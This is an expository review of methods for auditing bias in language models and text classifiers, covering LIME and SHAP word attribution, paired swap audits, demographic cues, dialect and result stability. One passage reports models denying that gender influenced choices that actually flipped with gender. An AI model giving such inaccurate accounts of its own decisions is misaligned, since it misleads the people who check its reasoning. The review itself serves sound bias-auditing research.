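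## Studies that used LIME and SHAP to find biased words

Most applied studies that look for biased words with LIME or SHAP explain a classifier that labels finished text, for example as sexist or not sexist. The scores describe that classifier, even if a language model wrote the text. Suppose a chatbot writes "The nurse finished her shift" and a stereotype detector flags the sentence because of "her". The explanation shows that the word affected the detector's output, but not why the chatbot wrote it. To find that out, an auditor would have to hide words in the chatbot's prompt, such as "nurse", and record how the probability of "her" changes.

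A few studies explain a language model's own probabilities or fit a simple model to many of its answers. An auditor can learn more from these studies about bias in the language model itself. A list of high-scoring words is stronger evidence if the researchers also changed the words to check their effect.

### Group names in classifiers of hate speech and sexism

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), by Kennedy and colleagues, describes an early case in which explanations exposed a bias. The classifiers they studied relied too heavily on words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black", which are common in harmless text. One of their examples is a sentence from the *New York Times* about ethnic hatred in Africa.

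Kennedy and colleagues used sampling and occlusion, a variant of ordinary occlusion. The method removes a word repeatedly, each time with different plausible words around it, and averages the change in the output. The resulting score reflects the word's importance across many contexts.

Kennedy and colleagues then tested their finding by training classifiers with a penalty on the importance of group names, without swapping the names in the text. Wang and colleagues later used such a penalty too. According to *Reproducibility Report* (2021), the penalty greatly reduced false positives on news articles that mention groups but would be expected to contain no hate speech.

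Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, applied SHAP to a classifier that detects sexist tweets. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on human-labelled tweets, and it classified 77% of English and 79% of Spanish test tweets correctly. For each word, they averaged the absolute SHAP scores over the tweets that the classifier correctly labelled as sexist. The top English words included "slut", "women", "girls" and "wife", and the top Spanish words included "mujeres" (women) and "masculino" (masculine).

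Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on content related to sexism. The presence of "slut" on the list supports this, but "women" is ambiguous. The classifier may use "women" to identify a tweet's topic and then classify the tweet by its other words. Or it may count any mention of women as evidence of sexism, much as the hate-speech classifiers did with "Muslim". False positives would help distinguish these possibilities, but the average includes only correct predictions. Mohammadi and colleagues also did not test the classifier by deleting or replacing "women" in harmless tweets.

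They also conclude that the classifier relies on content and not on correlates of demographic characteristics. But the study's demographic data described the people who labelled the tweets and were never given to the classifier. SHAP could score only the words of the tweets, so the annotators' age or ethnicity could not have appeared on the list.

A further experiment put the high-scoring words in bold in prompts that asked four language models to classify tweets. Accuracy on English tweets rose from 50% to 59% for Llama 3.2 3B but fell from 76% to 73% for GPT-4o. This tests whether the words are a useful hint to a model, but it can't show whether they bias the model, because the words themselves stayed the same.

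### Letters of recommendation

In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a letter still reveals the applicant's gender after the explicit clues are removed. They collected 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology residency programme, 69% of them for men. They replaced names with placeholders and male words with their female counterparts, so "he" became "she" and "father" became "mother". They then trained three language models, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and Llama 2, to predict the applicant's gender from the edited letters.

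With the original pronouns and titles, DistilBERT was 99.9% accurate. Without them, its accuracy fell to 63.3%, and the other two models did slightly worse. Always guessing "male" would be right 69% of the time, which is better than these results and the best accuracy of 68% given in the paper's abstract. Alexander and colleagues nevertheless call the models' accuracy well above chance.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because there are many more letters for men than for women. Average recall is a better one. It is the mean of the percentage of letters for women and the percentage of letters for men that the model classifies correctly, and it is 50% for a model that has learned nothing. DistilBERT guessed "female" for 40% of the letters for women and 26% of the letters for men. With about 900 test letters, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the letters contain some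 information about gender.

| | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 | Always guessing "male" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explicit clues | 63.3% | 61.0% | 61.2% | 69.0% |
| Accuracy without the SHAP words either | 59.7% | 58.5% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Average recall without explicit clues | 57.3% | 55.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% |
| Average recall without the SHAP words either | 56.0% | 57.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

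Alexander and colleagues averaged each word's SHAP score over the letters to find which words influenced the models' guesses, keeping only words that occurred at least 20 times. They computed scores for every letter with DistilBERT and RoBERTa, but for only 100 random letters with Llama 2 because of the computation required. A word that occurs 20 times in the whole collection may not occur at all in 100 letters, so the Llama 2 scores are much less reliable for rarer words.

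The words that pointed to a woman included "humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful", "emotional" and "children". Those that pointed to a man included "respectful", "humble", "military" and "combat".

Some of these words probably describe careers. A letter may mention combat because the applicant served in the army, and removing the word would hide a fact about that person. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also trained a classifier only on which of 251 topics each letter covered, and its average recall was 56%, almost the same as DistilBERT's. The information about gender may therefore come more from the letters' topics than from how the writers praise men and women.

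The researchers then tested the list by masking the ten highest-scoring nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender in the letters, up to 60 words in total, and training the models again. DistilBERT's average recall fell by 1.3 points and RoBERTa's rose by 2, changes small enough that they could easily come from chance.

After the words were removed, Llama 2's results were identical to those of a model that always guesses "male". Its macro F1, a measure that gives both genders equal weight, fell by 15.3 points, which Alexander and colleagues report as the largest effect of removing the words. But a failure in training seems a more likely cause, because the other two models could still find some information about gender in the same letters. Llama 2 has no mask token, so the researchers used its token for unknown text instead, which may have contributed.

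Even a reliable result would be hard to interpret unless the researchers also masked equally common words at random for comparison, because some of the drop could come from damage to the text. A small drop would not mean that SHAP had picked the wrong words, since a retrained model can learn to use other words that carry the same information.

Another test avoided this problem by masking one word at a time without retraining. Alexander and colleagues used letters that DistilBERT classified correctly at first but misclassified after they removed the words and retrained it. They counted how often masking a word changed the original model's guess and averaged the counts over balanced samples of men's and women's letters. Masking "liked" changed the guess from female to male 6 times and from male to female 0.4 times. This agrees with the word's SHAP score, but the counts are small.

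They ran the same test on words chosen by TF-IDF, which finds words that are unusually frequent in one group of texts. Masking "leadership" changed the guess from male to female 9 times and from female to male 3 times, so they conclude that the model associated the word with men. Yet "leadership" was more characteristic of the women's letters. The same contradiction appears for "research" and "support".

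The model may have learned something about these words that simple frequencies don't show. But masking nine of the ten TF-IDF words in the comparison, including "number" and "year", also changed more guesses from male to female than the reverse. Masking almost any word in these letters may have had that effect. Masking random words would show whether "leadership" differed from other words.

The study gives evidence about how people's letters for men and women differ and which differences the classifiers can use. It doesn't show that a language model would treat the applicants unequally. No model in the study selected applicants, and Alexander and colleagues had no data on who got a place.

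### Detectors of stereotypes

King, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HEARTS*, trained ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, to recognise stereotypes in single sentences. They explained its decisions with both LIME and SHAP and used the agreement between the two to measure confidence in the explanation. They calculated agreement as the cosine similarity of the two sets of word scores, which is 1 if the scores are proportional.

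They checked this on 5,060 sentences in which one marked word determines whether the sentence is a stereotype. LIME gave that word the largest score in 64% of the sentences. The average agreement between LIME and SHAP was 0.71 in those sentences and 0.55 in the others, so agreement helps identify explanations that found the right word. Agreement was only weakly correlated (0.18) with whether the detector's label was correct, leaving about 97% of the variation unexplained.

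High agreement also doesn't mean a decision was fair. If the detector flags a harmless sentence because it contains "Muslim", LIME and SHAP may both correctly give that word the highest score, even though the detector is biased.

King and colleagues compared the top words with the marked words but did not rerun the detector with those words changed. Their comparison is still better than only reading a list of top words, because the marked word determines the correct label in these sentences.

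They then used the detector to scan 16 language models released between 2023 and 2025. Each model wrote 30 short sentences from each of 35 neutral phrases, and the detector labelled all 1,050 of its sentences. The share labelled as stereotypes ranged from about 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 58% for Llama 3 70B. LIME and SHAP can explain why the ALBERT detector labelled one of Llama's sentences as a stereotype, but not which words in the prompt led Llama to write it.

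The detector's mistakes also affect the shares. If it caught 80% of stereotypes and wrongly flagged 20% of other sentences, a model that never wrote a stereotype would still have 20% of its sentences flagged. A true difference of 40 points between two models would appear as 24 points. The detector's actual accuracy varies by group, with a macro F1 score of 96.5% for stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people but only 65.4% for those about gender. The comparison also covers only 35 phrases, and repeating each one 30 times gives little information about how a model would complete others.

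In *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2025) compared four explanation methods with human judgement. They trained BERT to recognise gender stereotypes in short texts. Three annotators then highlighted the words that conveyed the stereotype in texts that BERT had correctly identified as stereotypes. Jeyaraj and Delany measured each method's overlap with the annotators as the number of words both chose, divided by the number either chose.

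| | Words chosen by at least two annotators | Words chosen by all three |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 32.4% | 23.9% |
| SHAP | 37.6% | 11.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 36.5% | 26.2% |
| Attention | 37.9% | 17.3% |

These figures are hard to interpret because the methods generally selected more words than the annotators. If annotators highlight two of the five content words in a text and a method selects all five, the overlap is 40%, which is higher than any figure in the table. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and attention also had 93 to 96% of their selected words in common, which would make sense if each had selected most of the text. A fairer comparison would limit every method to the number of words the annotators chose.

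Jeyaraj and Delany found it interesting that the methods rarely picked out pronouns such as "he" and "she". But they had ignored the scores for stop words, which are very common words that language software often filters out. Standard lists of stop words include these pronouns, so the filter may have produced the result. An auditor looking for gender bias should turn this filter off.

As with the test of *LIME-LLM* described earlier, low overlap with annotators doesn't make an explanation wrong. The three annotators also all agreed on a word in only 540 of 1,371 texts. Changing the words and rerunning the classifier would show which ones it used, but Jeyaraj and Delany only compared the lists.

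### Comments by football fans

Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025), in *Reversing Causal Assumptions*, used a classifier to study the people who wrote the text. They collected 23,801 comments that American football fans had posted on Reddit during games, and trained a small neural network to estimate from each comment how likely the fan's team was to win at that moment. Comments don't affect the game, so the network infers a cause (the state of the game) from its effect (the comment). They then used LIME, SHAP and occlusion to find which words are associated with winning and which with losing.

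Words such as "terrible" and "worst" were signs of losing, while "catch", "drive" and "kick" were signs of winning. Kaeberlein and Alikhani also looked for intergroup bias, the tendency to describe one's own group more favourably than others. They had GPT-4o label whether comments referred to the fan's own team or the opponents. Fans used words such as "love" and "mvp" (most valuable player) mostly about their own team, and words such as "garbage" and "horrible" mostly about opponents.

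Both steps were unreliable. In an earlier study, GPT-4o had an F1 score of only about 65% on this labelling task. The words about opponents included "embarrassing", which Kaeberlein and Alikhani consider implausible. The network's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.074. If the true probabilities of winning were spread evenly between 0 and 1, answering 0.5 every time would give an error of 0.083, so the network may have learned little.

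Kaeberlein and Alikhani interpreted the words without changing them. The word "coach", which was a sign of losing, shows why this is risky. They suggest that fans blame their leaders for failure, but also that fans use the word to express hostility towards the other team's coach, whose name they may not know. Either explanation is consistent with the word's score, but they report that a manual check of the comments supported the second explanation.

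The words describe how football fans write. They would be evidence about a language model only if the model had written the comments.

### A language model's own probabilities

In the toxicity test described in the previous section, Wang and colleagues explained language models' own yes-or-no answers. Gamboa and colleagues also explained language models directly, but with a score designed for pairs of sentences rather than with LIME or SHAP. They used 204 pairs in Filipino, each with a more stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped one. In one pair, Mr Reyes always reprimands his female helper in one sentence and his male helper in the other.

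For each word *u* that the two sentences share, they hid the word and had the model predict it in both versions:

$$b(u) = \sqrt{JSD(P_{u,more} \,\|\, G_u)} - \sqrt{JSD(P_{u,less} \,\|\, G_u)}$$

*P<sub>u,more</sub>* and *P<sub>u,less</sub>* are the model's probabilities for the hidden word in the more and the less stereotyped sentence. *G<sub>u</sub>* gives the correct word a probability of 1. *JSD* is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A negative score means the model predicts the word better in the more stereotyped sentence, so the word pushes the model towards preferring that sentence.

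This method swaps the group word but leaves the scored words unchanged. A negative score for "helper" shows that the model associates the word more with women than with men in this sentence, but not that replacing "helper" with "manager" would remove the preference.

In the example about Mr Reyes, a Filipino version of RoBERTa gave negative scores to the words for "reprimand" (−0.0065), "frequently" (−0.0059) and "helper" (−0.0032). Gamboa and colleagues suggest that the model may associate subordinate roles with women. But two grammatical markers had positive scores of 0.0078 and 0.0064, and the scores of all eight shared words add up to only about −0.0005.

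A sentence about a gay man raises a similar problem. Gamboa and colleagues describe the word for "fornicating" as having the most negative score, −0.0315, but their table gives "and" a score of −0.040. Anyone who looked only at words with an obvious link to the stereotype would miss the more negative score for "and".

Across the four models, the study found that words about people, objects and relationships often pushed towards the stereotyped sentence. It contrasts this with an earlier study of English, in which words for actions, such as crime and intimacy, stood out. But the evidence for some of these themes is thin. General relationship words pushed towards the stereotype in 55 to 62% of cases. The exact percentages fit totals of only 11 to 13 words per model, and a result such as 8 out of 13 could easily be due to chance.

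The method also ranked themes by their supposed contribution to the bias of SeaLLMs, a model for Southeast Asian languages, even though that model had almost no measured bias. It preferred the stereotyped sentence in 51.5% of pairs, where 50% would mean no preference. An auditor should therefore establish that a bias exists before using such a ranking to explain it.

### Simple models fitted to many answers

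Researchers can fit a simple model to a language model's answers and examine that model, instead of explaining the answers one at a time. Sovrano's test with planted rules did this, and *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) does it with a large set of simulated patients. One task was to estimate the glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how well the kidneys work. Doctors once used equations that adjusted this estimate for race, but researchers have since refuted that adjustment. Some language models showed little racial bias in their estimates, but others showed more than the old equations.

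This is evidence about the language models themselves. Simulated patients also let researchers vary race while keeping age and test results the same, which isn't possible with real letters of recommendation.

A simple model is useful for an audit only if it reproduces the language model's answers well, which can be tested by comparing its predictions with the language model's answers about new patients. The study's defense of its approach rests partly on less relevant evidence, that a fitted model predicted cardiovascular disease in real patients better than traditional tools did. A simple model could predict disease accurately and still misrepresent how the language model uses race.

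The simple model must also be fitted to the language model's outputs. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, applied SHAP to a logistic regression that predicted human annotators' ratings from attributes such as age, race and gender. The regression used no language-model output. A high score for race therefore means that people's ratings varied by race, and doesn't show how a language model reacts to race.

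Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked five language models how a person with certain attributes would rate a text, for example for toxicity or politeness. They then tested whether attributes with high SHAP scores were also the ones that most improved the models' agreement with human ratings. The 25 correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.57, and none was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because each task had only five to nine attributes. With five attributes, an exact two-sided test is significant at the 5% level only if the two rankings match perfectly or are exactly reversed.

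The experiments that changed the prompts are more informative about the language models. Adding the annotator's race to the prompt for politeness ratings lowered Llama 3.2 3B's agreement with human ratings from 0.35 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model evidently responded to the annotator's race, but the overall figure doesn't show whose ratings it predicted worse. An auditor would need separate results for each racial group to tell whether the drop reflects demographic bias.

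## Audits that swap names, identity terms and wording

In a swap audit, researchers write two versions of a prompt that differ in one respect, send both to the model, and repeat this with hundreds or thousands of prompts. Any difference between the two answers comes from the changed words or from chance, and a statistical test can show whether chance is a plausible explanation. Economists have long tested employers in a similar way, with fictitious job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

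### Counting the decisions that flip

Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 loan applications, each in a Christian and a Muslim version.

| | Muslim version approved | Muslim version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Christian version approved | 520 | 50 |
| Christian version rejected | 30 | 400 |

The model approves 570 Christian versions and 550 Muslim ones, a gap of 2 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no decisions, ignores the 920 applications with the same decision in both versions and looks only at the 80 that flipped. If religion made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is

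$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(50-30)^2}{80} = 5$$

Chance alone would produce a value this high about 2.5% of the time. If an auditor treated the two sets of applications as unrelated samples, the p-value would be about 0.37, because differences between the applicants' finances would count as noise.

McNemar's test detects only a net effect. Model B, the invented lender that favoured Christians for home loans and Muslims for car loans, would flip 40 decisions in each direction, so the statistic would be zero unless the auditor tested the two loan types separately.

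The total number of flips can include decisions that would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites measurements of a clinical AI agent that acted differently in 8.7% of pairs of identical prompts. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about controlled substances. If a swap flips 8% of such an agent's decisions, the flips may therefore be due only to randomness. Chance flips tend to cancel out in McNemar's test, but they make a real effect harder to detect.

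Testing many groups, models and tasks will also produce false alarms. With 36 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0014 here, so the p-value of 0.025 above would no longer be significant. Holm's method applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, uses 0.05 divided by 35 for the next smallest, and continues until a p-value misses its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, which suits auditors who will follow up each finding.

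The 2-point gap is an average over all the applications, so the auditor doesn't have to combine local explanations. Nor can any of the effect of "Muslim" be attributed to a neighbouring word. But the auditor has to decide in advance what to swap, and the swap misses disparities that arise through a proxy, such as the district in Model A.

### Contested terms in political questions

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped terms to measure terminology bias. Their dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten topics, including abortion, gun control and the war in Gaza, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some topics apply in only one or two countries, so there are 23 combinations of topic and country. A language model proposed pairs of terms used by opposing sides. The researchers reviewed the pairs, then wrote two versions of each question, one with each side's terms.

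Ten models answered every version five times in two formats. They chose a position on a five-point scale in one format and wrote freely in the other, where three language models then rated the position each text took. On a sample of 200 answers, the median of the three ratings correlated at 0.85 with human ratings.

On average, the two wordings produced answers 0.74 points apart on the five-point scale. The shift went towards the side whose terms the question used in all 20 combinations of model and format, and every shift was statistically significant. In some pairs, the model changed sides altogether:

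| | Multiple choice | Free text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The three closed models differed greatly, although the table seems to show that closed models are steadier than open-weight models, which anyone can download. In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

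The reversal rates are less certain than the average shift. For free text from the open-weight models, the rate ranged from 7.8 to 20.5% depending on which language model did the rating. Some reversals are probably noise, since repeated runs of the same multiple-choice question sometimes gave contradictory answers. But noise would not consistently favour the side whose terms appear in the question, so it can't explain the average shift.

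The effect also varied by topic. It was 1.10 points for Gaza and 1.01 for gun control, but only 0.28 for immigration, the usual example of loaded vocabulary.

The rival terms are not always synonyms, so it is harder to say how much of the shift is bias. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues treat differences in meaning as part of the political signal they are testing. Their 0.74-point shift therefore includes the effect of those differences, and the shift between terms with the same meaning could be much smaller.

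Some pairs avoid this problem. "Estate tax" and "death tax" name the same American tax, so a model's answers are inconsistent if they favor abolishing one but not the other. An auditor could report such pairs separately. For the rest, experts could judge whether the ideal answers differ, as Pfohl and colleagues had them do for medical questions.

A model might also infer a user's politics from a loaded term, for example taking "illegal immigrants" as a sign that the user is conservative, and then agree with them. The models' answers did depend on stated politics, differing by 0.61 to 1.48 points between users described as liberal and users described as conservative. To test this, an auditor could state the user's politics in every prompt and check whether the terms still change the answers.

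### Letting a language model propose the swaps

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice of what to swap. Their system sorts the texts for a task, such as loan applications, into ten groups and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 texts, but not the audited model's answers, and proposes attributes that might affect the decision. It also writes instructions for adding each attribute to a text and for removing it. The system uses these instructions to make pairs of texts. A check then discards attributes whose pairs also differ in other ways, which removed 42% of the candidates.

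The system then applies McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction, starting with 20 texts per group and doubling the number at each stage. It stops testing an attribute once the effect is clear or has almost no chance of becoming significant, which saves about a third of the queries.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The effects they report range from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Some of the larger ones were:

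| Task | Model | Attribute | Change in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Spanish language ability | +4.0 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | English proficiency | +4.8 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | +4.4 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | +6.0 |
| Admissions | Gemma 3 12B | White-sounding name | −5.8 |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Female | +6.0 |

Every gender bias they found favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. But only 67% of the effects had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, which is odd because all the effects had passed a stricter test. The intervals may have ignored the pairing. Ignoring it would have hidden a real difference in the invented example above.

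The system reports a bias only if the model cited the attribute as a reason for its decision in at most 30% of the flipped pairs. For the religious bias in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, the figure was 12.4%. The system reported no biases for Grok 4.1 Fast in university admissions, largely because the model discussed most demographic factors openly, but Arcuschin and colleagues note that the biases were still there. An auditor who wants to find every bias would need to remove this filter.

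A model's account of its decisions is also unreliable when the prompt asks about bias directly. Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, gave seven models scenarios in which two people proposed different decisions. Changing only the people's genders flipped the model's choice in 3 to 10% of pairs on average, depending on the model. When a man and a woman disagreed, the models chose the woman's decision 52 to 55% of the time. The prompt also asked whether gender had influenced the choice, and the models often answered no, even where the choice had flipped.

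Systems that generate hypotheses about bias automatically weaken the case for using attribution to discover biases. One such system found a preference for formally worded loan applications, although nobody had told it to look for one. Word scores would not show this preference clearly because its effect is spread over too many words.

But the system can only test attributes that a language model proposes after reading 30 texts. Tone and fluency are natural guesses for loan applications, but attribution is probably still better at finding accidental associations, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting".

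Arcuschin and colleagues tested the system on planted biases. They secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain attributes, and the system detected 34 of the 40 biases. In all six misses, the filter wrongly classified the model as having cited the attribute. Since no miss came from failing to propose an attribute, the researchers presumably supplied the attributes themselves. If so, the test measured whether the system could detect a bias when given the attribute, not whether it could find the attribute on its own.

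The system also accepts hypotheses from outside, so an auditor could use it to test the words with the highest attribution scores.

### The choice of cue

A swap audit changes only a signal of a person's race, and different signals can give different results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled whether the user was Black or White in four ways: a first name, an explicit statement, an earlier conversation by someone from that group, and the use of African American Vernacular English.

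In eight of the nine model-task combinations, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions. An auditor using a single cue would have found a gap in a different direction from the majority of cues 32% of the time for race and 23% of the time for gender.

These figures probably overstate the problem. Two cues count as opposed if their estimates fall on different sides of equality and their confidence intervals don't overlap, so one of them could still be indistinguishable from no gap. Names and earlier conversations mostly gave results close to equality. It is also unclear whether the majority of the cues is right.

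Some cues may be too weak to signal a user's group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, the models identified Black users in 99% of cases from an explicit statement. They did so in only 5 to 36% of cases from names, depending on the model and the list of names, and in less than 2% from earlier conversations. If a name swap shows no effect, the model may treat the groups equally, or it may not have connected the name with a group.

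Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the results for each one separately. This seems right, because averaging the results would hide the differences an auditor needs to explain.

### Formats, borderline cases and null results

An earlier study of charitable aid found that the same models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on profiles from *AgentFairBench* and asked five models to rate the profiles, accept or reject them, and rank them. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

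The order of the candidates still affected the rankings. The first candidate on the list gained 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the data don't establish that the order effect is really larger. Order can matter far more in a forced choice. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) found that small models asked which of two names fitted a sentence were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to choose the first as the second. The paper's two tables list different versions of some models, so the exact figures are doubtful, but an auditor should still vary the order.

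Showing a model nearly identical applications side by side can also make the test useless. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models always ranked candidates equal when they differed only in name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The researchers therefore hid the names among profiles of different quality, which made the models much less likely to describe the task as a fairness test.

An audit can overstate the difference between groups of names if they appear on different applications. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White names under reworded instructions, but the two groups had appeared on different applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

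Their null result seems to conflict with the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.2, which rules out effects of 3 points in that test. But with about 600 decisions per race, that gap is roughly one decision. The names almost never changed the outcome, probably because most of the 12 hiring profiles were clearly qualified or clearly unqualified. Such a test could miss a bias that affects only borderline applicants. The two studies also used different models.

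*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) shows that an audit's result can depend on which cases it includes. Eleven models rated the priority of 15 emergency scenarios in versions that differed in a person's race, gender or religious appearance. Six scenarios described violence in progress, such as a stabbing, and produced almost no bias in any model. The measured bias came from the other nine, where the threat was less clear. An audit of only the violent scenarios would have found almost no bias, and averaging over all 15 would have understated the bias in the less clear ones.

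A non-significant result is also weak evidence of equal treatment unless the test could have found a difference. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on descriptions of pain that varied the patient's race and sex. None of their 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, so they added equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. These tests ruled out any difference of more than one point in pain ratings from 0 to 10, but their first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid prescriptions.

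The first study used only six medical cases. If each case counts as one observation, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2<sup>6</sup>, or 0.031. With seven groups to compare against White men, Holm's method requires a p-value below 0.007 for the first finding. No result could then have met that threshold, however many times the researchers queried the models. The second study's results deserve more weight because it added 50 cases written by a clinician.

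The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another, though differences in software and prompt format may account for part of this gap.

### Results that expire

New York City requires an independent bias audit of the AI tools employers use in hiring, and an audit can serve as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether results last that long. In September 2025, Facchini asked four models how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name through the same service.

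The prompts for GPT-4.1 were identical in both years, but the pattern of its preferences changed (p = 0.005 for nine effects tested together). The 2025 data don't record which version of the model answered, so the evidence that it was the same model comes from the program that sent the requests.

It is less clear which preferences changed. In 2025, founders with French names received 0.30 standard deviations more than those with White American names, and in 2026 this advantage was gone. The change is highly significant if each of the 5,400 answers per year counts as a separate observation, but the audit used only six French names, and the corrected p-value was 0.131 when Facchini treated the name as the unit of analysis. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about French names in general needs to test more names, because more answers about the same six would not show whether the result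 holds for others.

Some biases kept the same direction from the old models to the new ones, but their size changed. Founders from elite universities and female founders received more money in all 16 runs across the old and new models. A degree from an elite university is not a demographic group, and investors may have good reasons to value it. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

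Facchini recommends repeating audits whenever the model changes and recording the version with every answer. These steps may not be enough, because Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations within five weeks while the model's name stayed the same.

### Dialect

No single word marks a dialect or any of the writing styles that Priest compared. A swap audit can instead rewrite the whole text and compare two versions with the same meaning.

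In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues compared how language models responded to Standard American English and African American English. Most of the models they tested associated African American English with adjectives more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that researchers had recorded from people since the 1930s. When the prompt stated the speaker's race, the associations were much more favourable. According to a summary posted by the Inclusive Design Research Centre, the models were also more likely to suggest that speakers of the dialect should have less prestigious jobs, be convicted of crimes and be sentenced to death.

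Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the method to Nigerian English in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They used 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured the probability that ten open-weight models assigned to adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady" for the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with standard American English, negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after African American English and 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin. They were about 15% less probable after Nigerian Standard English, a more prestigious variety.

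Orji argues in *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) that any difference must come from the dialect, because the four versions have the same meaning. But dialect text contains spellings and constructions that are rare in the training data, and these could affect the probabilities without any stereotype. A stereotype should make "loud" more probable and "quiet" less probable, or the reverse, but in the roommate test Nigerian Pidgin made both more probable, by about 42% and 39%.

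Abdullah and Orji also ran a control that replaced the dialect with a trivial difference, such as whether a person liked red or blue. Dialect had only modestly larger effects than the control. They report a correlation of 0.92 between how unpredictable a variety was to the models and how negative the adjectives were, but this rests on four varieties and has a p-value of about 0.08. Changes in the probability of adjectives don't establish that a model would reject a tenant.

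Audits of actual services are more relevant to users. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus gave worse answers to prompts in minoritised English dialects, and that typos made the problem worse. Worse answers harm these users whether the cause is prejudice or poor comprehension, but the remedy may differ. To separate the causes, an auditor could also test standard English prompts with enough typos to make them as hard for the model to process as the dialect prompts.

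Some researchers look for group information inside the model instead. A model represents a prompt as lists of numbers while processing it, and a pattern in these numbers may correspond to a race or gender. Researchers can strengthen or weaken that pattern and observe whether the decision changes. Abdullah and Orji describe work by Himelstein and colleagues (2026), who found biased demographic preferences in the internal layers of ten models before any output appeared. Arcuschin and colleagues cite evidence from Karvonen and Marks (2025) that these internal representations cause bias in hiring decisions. This method could reveal a dialect's influence without assigning it to individual words, but a model can also react to a dialect without identifying the group. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, OLMo2 7B never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet it showed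 the largest gaps between that dialect and standard English. Studying internal patterns also requires the model's weights, so outside auditors can't do it with most commercial models.

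## Scanning the answers for word choice and sentiment

A swap audit is easiest to interpret when the model answers with a decision or a rating. When the model writes summaries or stories, any two will nearly always differ, so an auditor has to collect many of them and look for recurring differences. Lexical scans compare word choice, and sentiment scans compare emotional tone.

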